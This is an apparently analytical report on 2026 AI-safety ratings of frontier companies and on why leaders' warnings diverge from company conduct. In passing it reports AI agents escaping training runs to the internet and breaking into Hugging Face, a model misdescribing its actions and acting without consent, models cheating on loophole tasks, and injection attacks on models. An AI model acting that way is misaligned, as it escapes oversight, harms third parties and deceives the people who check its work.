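| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | F | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | – | Not graded | F |

Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk even at the top three companies, which did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on methods that inspect a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". OpenAI's experience in June supports this objection. An alert led its staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue.

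### Errors and changes in the grades

The institute grades OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text. In the table, a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's minimum. xAI's 0.65, for example, is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's grade is a C.

OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03. If five reviewers grade each of the six domains, one reviewer lowering one grade from C+ to C reduces the overall score by 0.3 / (5 × 6), or 0.01, so three such changes would account for the whole decline. Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left the panel, and Trager had joined. The changes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores are therefore too small to mean anything, and the change in Google DeepMind's means little.

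The Future of Life Institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety. This is literally true, but the best grade in its table is a D+, one step lower. The sentence appears in the full text, in the two-page summary and on the institute's website, so journalists could easily repeat it and make the leading companies look slightly better than the reviewers rated them.

Some of the larger score changes may partly reflect which companies answered the survey. Meta answered it after declining to in the winter, and its score rose by 0.22. xAI answered in the winter but not this time, and its score fell by 0.52. Both changes also had other causes. Meta had published a more detailed framework, and reviewers criticised xAI because its Grok model had produced sexual images of people, including minors. DeepSeek's score fell the most, although it did not answer the survey either time.

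Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers praised the new version for its detailed definitions and provisions for outside review, and may have thought these outweighed the lost promise. But anyone who looked only at the grades would think Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

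### The finding that rhetoric outpaces behaviour

One of the Future of Life Institute's main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". The institute writes that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Its evidence is mainly two sets of notes that it gave the reviewers, one on what leaders had said about extreme risks and one on how the companies had responded to proposed laws.

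Reviewers contrasted Hassabis's statements with Google's conduct, calling the company "largely uncooperative on policy". Google itself opposed California's SB 1047. For the later bills in California, New York and Illinois, however, the notes rely on the positions of trade associations that represent Google or have ties to it, which is weaker evidence because an association may take a position that some of its members did not ask for. Part of the gap is also a difference between two executives, since Hassabis does not run Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out on AI.

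The case against xAI is mostly about its silence on AI regulation. The company has been silent on SB 53, and the notes contain no public position from it on New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or the European Union's AI Act. A company may have many reasons to stay out of politics, but Elon Musk told a jury that AI "could kill us all", so one would expect xAI to have a position on at least one law meant to prevent that.

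For OpenAI, reviewers cited its changing position on the Illinois bill, its connection to the super PAC that Brockman helped found, and its opposition to SB 53. But according to the institute's notes, OpenAI took no public position on SB 53. The reviewers may have been thinking of OpenAI's letter asking Governor Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, which was unhelpful to the bill's supporters but did not state opposition to it.

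Of the three leaders, only Altman fits the word "reassuring". The institute's own notes record that Hassabis called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous". The difference matters because a leader who sincerely thought AI was safe would have little reason to support regulation, and his company could lobby against it without contradicting him. Hassabis and Musk can be accused of inconsistency because they warn of disaster while their companies resist or ignore rules intended to prevent it.

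The finding leaves out Anthropic, although the institute did find a gap between words and practice there. The notes describe a "dissonance" between Amodei's increasingly sharp warnings and the company's weakening of its own commitments. The institute can defend the omission because the finding concerns business conduct and legislation, and Anthropic has supported several safety bills.

None of the 37 indicators directly compares what leaders say with their companies' safety practice. The closest are one on whether companies kept their Seoul commitment to publish frameworks and one on whether their whistleblowing record matches their policy. Another indicator gives a company credit if its leaders speak publicly about extreme risks, so a chief executive's warnings can raise the company's grade even if its conduct contradicts them.

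### How far the index can be trusted

The Future of Life Institute describes the purpose of its grades as making companies' safety practices comparable and "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its president, Max Tegmark, used the winter results to argue for "an FDA for AI" (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

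An organisation that campaigns for regulation can still grade fairly, but two of the indicators concern the institute's own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the statement against superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, full marks on these two instead of none would add 4.3 × (2/10) × (1/6), or about 0.14, to a company's overall score. That is nearly five times the decline that lowered OpenAI's grade from a C+.

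The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 during its dispute with Musk. Most people would call this a conflict, though she may have graded OpenAI fairly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether hers differed from the others. The institute shows no sign of favouring its donors, since xAI received an F even though Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

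The index's ranking does not depend on its information-sharing domain. If that domain is removed and the other five are averaged, using the numerical values of their letter grades, the order of the top four companies and the bottom three stays the same. The index may still reward openness more than safety, because reviewers also rely on published documents in the other domains.

OpenAI's grades show how much reviewers can miss. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because the company ran a wide range of tests and worked with many outside testers. The institute published this ranking a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its notes on existential safety also included OpenAI's description of how it monitored its internal coding agents. By the time evidence collection closed on 3 June, agents in OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet, but the company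 had not yet made that public, so reviewers could not have known.

The reviewers identified internal deployment as a neglected risk. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use. It admitted testing too late and received a public recommendation to fix this, while companies that disclosed nothing about this avoided that criticism.

Mistral, one of the companies with low grades, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. It also argued that independent scrutiny of such models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral is partly right, since one indicator covers protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to provide once the weights are public. But the institute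 also counts open weights as a form of access for outside researchers, which helps companies like Mistral. Mistral could also have published a safety framework while keeping its weights open, but it had still not done so.

Z.ai's survey answers are harder to reconcile with the reviewers' charge of "complete passivity" about extreme risks. The company said it had an unpublished strategy for them, kept logs of all internal use for at least 30 days and monitored suspicious outputs as they appeared. Nobody has verified these claims. If they are true, Z.ai does more than its F grade suggests, although outsiders have no reason to be confident in a strategy they cannot read.

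The summer edition is still the institute's latest, so its grades do not reflect the attacks by AI agents, OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's delay or the arrival of embedded evaluators.

### Ratings of frameworks, promises and models

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates the text of companies' safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper by six authors connected with SaferAI, explains the approach and scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The ratings do not measure whether companies follow their frameworks.

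Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, ran two projects that examined the companies in more technical detail. AI Lab Watch, last updated on 15 September 2025, assessed what companies do to prevent catastrophes. AI Safety Claims, last updated on 1 September 2025, examined companies' claims about the safety of their models. That site predates all of 2026's models and incidents, but a current version would be very useful for judging what leaders said that year.

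The AI Safety Index draws on these projects, so its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, and Stein-Perlman's list of research papers for existential safety. However, its own reviewers assign the grades, and they don't simply count papers. OpenAI received a higher grade than Google DeepMind, although the extended list has 28 papers from OpenAI and 40 from Google DeepMind.

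A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compares promises with conduct most directly. The researchers scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Companies that scored zero had disclosed nothing that earned credit, but their weights may still have been protected. The Future of Life Institute avoids grading weight protection because companies so rarely disclose what they do.

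In an older comparison, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence checked companies' policies against 42 recommended practices and found that none met more than 82% of them. The best results in these two exercises are much higher than SaferAI's 35%, or Anthropic's 2.66 out of 4.3 (62%) in the AI Safety Index. The percentages are not on a common scale, but the difference makes sense because the 2023 commitments covered things such as tests and public reports, which a company can provide without having a credible plan to control a superintelligence.

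The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, close to the 37 of 2023, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers had added new criteria and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle. DeepSeek and Meta scored poorly despite releasing open models, which weakens Mistral's argument that openness makes up for other omissions.

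Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, tests the models themselves. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in late 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that on tasks that offered a loophole, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 25 scenarios, so if each counts equally, one scenario can change the result by four percentage points. That is enough to explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the gap between either of them and Google.

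Google did best on another of the tracker's tests, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. The attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. But its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be good for another group to repeat the test that OpenAI won.

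| Rating | Latest version | What it measures | Does it compare statements with practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | Published practice, survey answers and some model tests | Mainly in reviewers' comments |
| SaferAI | July 2026 | The text of safety frameworks | No |
| AI Lab Watch | 15 September 2025 | Efforts to prevent catastrophes | No |
| AI Safety Claims | 1 September 2025 | Companies' claims about their models' safety | Yes |
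| White House commitments study | 2025 | Disclosed conduct on eight promises | Yes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2025 | Disclosure about main models | No |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Late 2026 | Behaviour of models in tests | No |

These methods give the most consistent results for xAI, which does badly on published safety practice, on disclosure and in Gray Swan's test for cheating. The Future of Life Institute's politics are unlikely to explain all three results. The methods are much less consistent about which company is best. OpenAI came first on keeping the White House promises, Anthropic has the highest grade for safety practice, and Google's model was the hardest to hijack. None of these results supports a claim that a company can control a superintelligence, and the institute's reviewers gave no company more than a D+ on that.

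## Why statements and practice differ

Outside graders can describe a gap between a leader's warnings and a company's conduct, but they cannot observe the motives behind it. People who follow the industry offer five main explanations. Competition may keep sincere leaders from acting unless their rivals do too. Warnings may help large companies get rules that suit them, or may advertise a product by stressing its power. Leaders may have changed their minds as evidence arrived, and some may not control what their companies do. Several explanations could be true at once, and one that fits OpenAI may not fit xAI.

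### What costly conduct can show

A chief executive risks very little by giving a speech about danger, so the speech is poor evidence of what he believes. Altman and Brockman risked almost as little with the limits they proposed on 30 November, because they named no number that OpenAI would have to respect. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, described OpenAI's essay as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". A company has more to lose when it delays a model or publishes an embarrassing incident, so those actions should give outsiders better evidence of what it believes.

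How much more depends on what the company gets in return. Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and brings in *b* through reputation, recruits and political goodwill. Leaders who care only about the company will take the measure if *b* > *c*. Leaders who also place a value *v* on reducing the risk will take it if *b* + *v* > *c*. The measure therefore separates the two groups only when

*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

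Both groups would take a cheaper measure, and neither would take a more expensive one.

Anthropic's sacrifices for safety are hard to interpret because Amodei thinks responsible practices also greatly help a company compete. In his second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practices, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, companies that don't care about risk will copy the careful ones, as he wants, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which companies care.

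According to Diario TI, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and plans to add more than 100, including leaders of its capabilities work. Those people could have been improving products, so *c* is substantial, though it may still be smaller than *b*.

A purely commercial company might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as OpenAI did, even though that decision looks costly too. The model misdescribed its own actions and sometimes carried on without the user's consent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic*. OpenAI gave better evidence of sincerity when it published incidents before any outsider had found them. Doing so brought the company little obvious benefit, and its own reports now support much of California's case against it.

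### Competition and new evidence

The companies mostly attribute the difference to competition. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman wrote in their November essay that OpenAI's September pause did real harm to its competitive position. They also praised competition for driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as claiming in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

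Competition is not the only obstacle, because some leaders have failed to take precautions that wouldn't slow them down or to support rules that would bind everyone. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 30 days before it emailed the Australian agency, and an earlier email would not have set it back against Anthropic or Google. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law that would have applied to OpenAI's rivals as well. Competition is a much better explanation of why no company has stopped for a year.

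Amodei says he changed his mind because of new evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack cannot explain earlier calls for a slowdown. On 11 June, a month before the attack, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown. The acceleration might explain those papers, though Amodei dates it only to "roughly this summer".

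New evidence explains Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even less well. Amodei had argued a month earlier that AI systems were already proving hard to control, which was a reason to keep the promise. Anthropic cited competition. The evidence explanation fits Altman better, because his statements and OpenAI's conduct both became more cautious after its agents had caused harm. If this explanation is right, a long run of reassuring results should also make these leaders calmer, but nobody has yet been able to test that.

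### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. The best-known person to accuse AI companies of this is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article from Freedom Bunker, reports his remarks. In May 2025 Sacks agreed that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of hype. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called the testing body that Amodei and Hassabis wanted a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that the delays it caused would let China win.

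His claim about evidence would be harder to make after the incidents of 2026, but rules can favour large companies even if the danger is real. From the right, Lowe Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic cannot afford to lose an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. From the left, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

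It is better to judge a proposal by its content than by the proposer's motives. Diario TI reports that Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, let states set stricter rules and leave developers open to civil lawsuits. A company trying to crush start-ups or protect itself would ask for the opposite. However, Tech Trenches points out that a developer trying to reach the frontier would have the same overhead as Anthropic but a fraction of the money. Anthropic had just listed in an $81 billion offering.

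Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico revealed on 16 October. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the wording on state law.

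This draft is evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, since a rare court order would not require approval for every model. It fits a different version, in which a large company prefers one light federal rule to several stricter state ones. Amodei asked for much more in his November essay than this draft contains. He may have listened to the critics, or Anthropic may be asking for less in private than in public. The next bill its lobbyists support should help show which explanation is right.

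Arthur Mensch makes the accusation as the head of Mistral, which competes with larger AI companies. In February he called warnings of catastrophe mainly distraction tactics and said the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, according to Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026). In September he said the American safety debate had become a cover for some competitors' negligence, though he accepted that agents with many tools are hard to predict. In early October he suggested that some large companies may stress the risks because this helps limit competition, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026).

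Mensch also has a financial interest. He answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "Don't pace" while Mistral was raising €3 billion to catch up, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest would have to dismiss Mensch's reassurance for the same reason.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and does not run a rival company, makes a similar complaint. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers such as military AI. However, Amodei based much of his September essay on the Hugging Face attack and mentioned Anthropic's own incidents, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted to distract people from its failures. This does not answer Shoker's point about military uses.

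Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This answers the suspicion that it started doing so to help its share sale, but it could still have been seeking rules that favour it throughout that time.

### Marketing and the calendar

The marketing explanation is that a company calling its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful. Critics mainly cite the timing. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed confidentially to go public, and three days later co-founder Jack Clark published a paper on AI that builds itself. Amodei's first essay came ten days before Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came 11 days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches says that every warning this year came close to a product launch or financing, but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned this.

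The three warnings could easily have fallen close to company events by chance. From 1 June to 30 November, Anthropic filed for its flotation, published its prospectus, listed its shares and released new models on at least four dates. Of the 183 days in that period, 126 (69%) were within 11 days of one of these seven events. Three warnings on random dates would all have fallen that close to an event about a third of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). Deliberate timing would make such a match at most about three times as likely as chance would.

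The essay of 30 November also came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares, though it could still have benefited founders and staff who held shares. The stock rose more than 10% that day, but The Business Times describes this as a rebound from the previous week's slide, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock by the close. There was also a political reason to publish then, because large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

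The prospectus is a more direct test because Anthropic wrote it for investors. If danger sold shares, the company should have emphasised it there. Mowshowitz found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Soha's *Anthropic hướng tới IPO kỷ lục* reports that it devotes 93 pages to risks, including models that get around oversight. However, listing risks protects a company from lawsuits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a further warning that safety measures may slow progress and hurt revenue, which an investor would read as a cost.

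Amodei was also warning about risks before the flotation. He did so in Senate testimony in July 2023, where he added that being at the frontier put Anthropic "in a strong position to develop safety techniques" (Amodei, 2023). This was a convenient conclusion for a company that was already raising private money. A more plausible version of the marketing charge is that Anthropic uses its caution to attract customers, which is close to what Amodei says about the Race to the Top. The company's leaders could do this and still believe their warnings.

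### Who controls the company

A leader's words and a company's conduct can differ because different people are responsible for them. Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory but does not set Google's lobbying policy. This is not the whole explanation, because the gap also exists at xAI, which Musk runs. xAI stayed silent on a California bill similar to one he had supported.

Mowshowitz says that special shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that investors will be angry if a rival releases a stronger chatbot and Anthropic looks too safe. Those investors could sell their shares but could not easily remove the founders, so investor pressure would be a weak excuse if the company became less careful.

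Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after a missed revenue target. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 45% in the third quarter, Soha reports, and the company still went ahead with its training delay. This is an early sign that the authority might remain, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so the pressure was not yet severe.

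The way a company is organised can also lead its leaders to give false reassurance without being dishonest. OpenAI's leaders did not know what their own incident responders had found before July. A chief executive who relies on incomplete reports can sincerely say that controls are working when they have already failed.

The AI scholar Gary Marcus supports democratic oversight but says ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous products companies release, according to EconoTimes. His objection applies whatever the leaders' motives are.

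### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

If either competition or regulatory capture explains the gap between statements and practice, we would expect a leading company to ask for rules that cover all its rivals. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company leader could want that because they care about safety but fear falling behind, or because they cynically want to stay ahead.

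Support for a rule that would hurt the leading company more than its rivals could help distinguish concern about safety from regulatory capture. The waiting period Amodei supports may be such a rule, because it would most hurt the developer whose new models speed up research the most, and others could catch up while it waited. His support is therefore some evidence against regulatory capture, though Congress has not yet required anyone to comply.

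On 19 September, a week after Amodei's first essay, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Opus 5.5 came out three days later. That decision could have come from a sincere company under competitive pressure or from one that used safety as advertising.

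| Conduct | Explanations it fits | Explanations it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Altman ask for rules that bind every frontier developer | Competition, capture, marketing, new evidence | None |
| Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 after calling for slower progress | Competition, marketing | None clearly |
| Anthropic plays down danger in its prospectus | Marketing of caution | Marketing of danger |
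| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competition | New evidence of danger |
| OpenAI takes 30 days to notify the Australian agency | Organisation | Competition |
| xAI stays silent on SB 53 | Cheap talk by Musk | Competition, organisation |

### Practice that is better than the rhetoric

Sometimes a company does more than its leaders' statements suggest. Meta may be an example, because Zuckerberg said little about control for years and the company then extended its safety framework to cover loss of control. But this is only a change on paper, and Meta may have made it because California now requires large developers to publish frameworks. Delaying Muse was a bigger sacrifice, but Meta also benefited from it, because Zuckerberg used the delay to argue against an industry-wide slowdown. Meta's rhetoric was also no longer muted after Wang's November essay.

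Anthropic's October prospectus for investors is a stronger example. Mowshowitz read it as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise limit the pace of its development only if the rest of the industry did too. But the same document disclosed Anthropic's training delay, which did not depend on what its rivals did.
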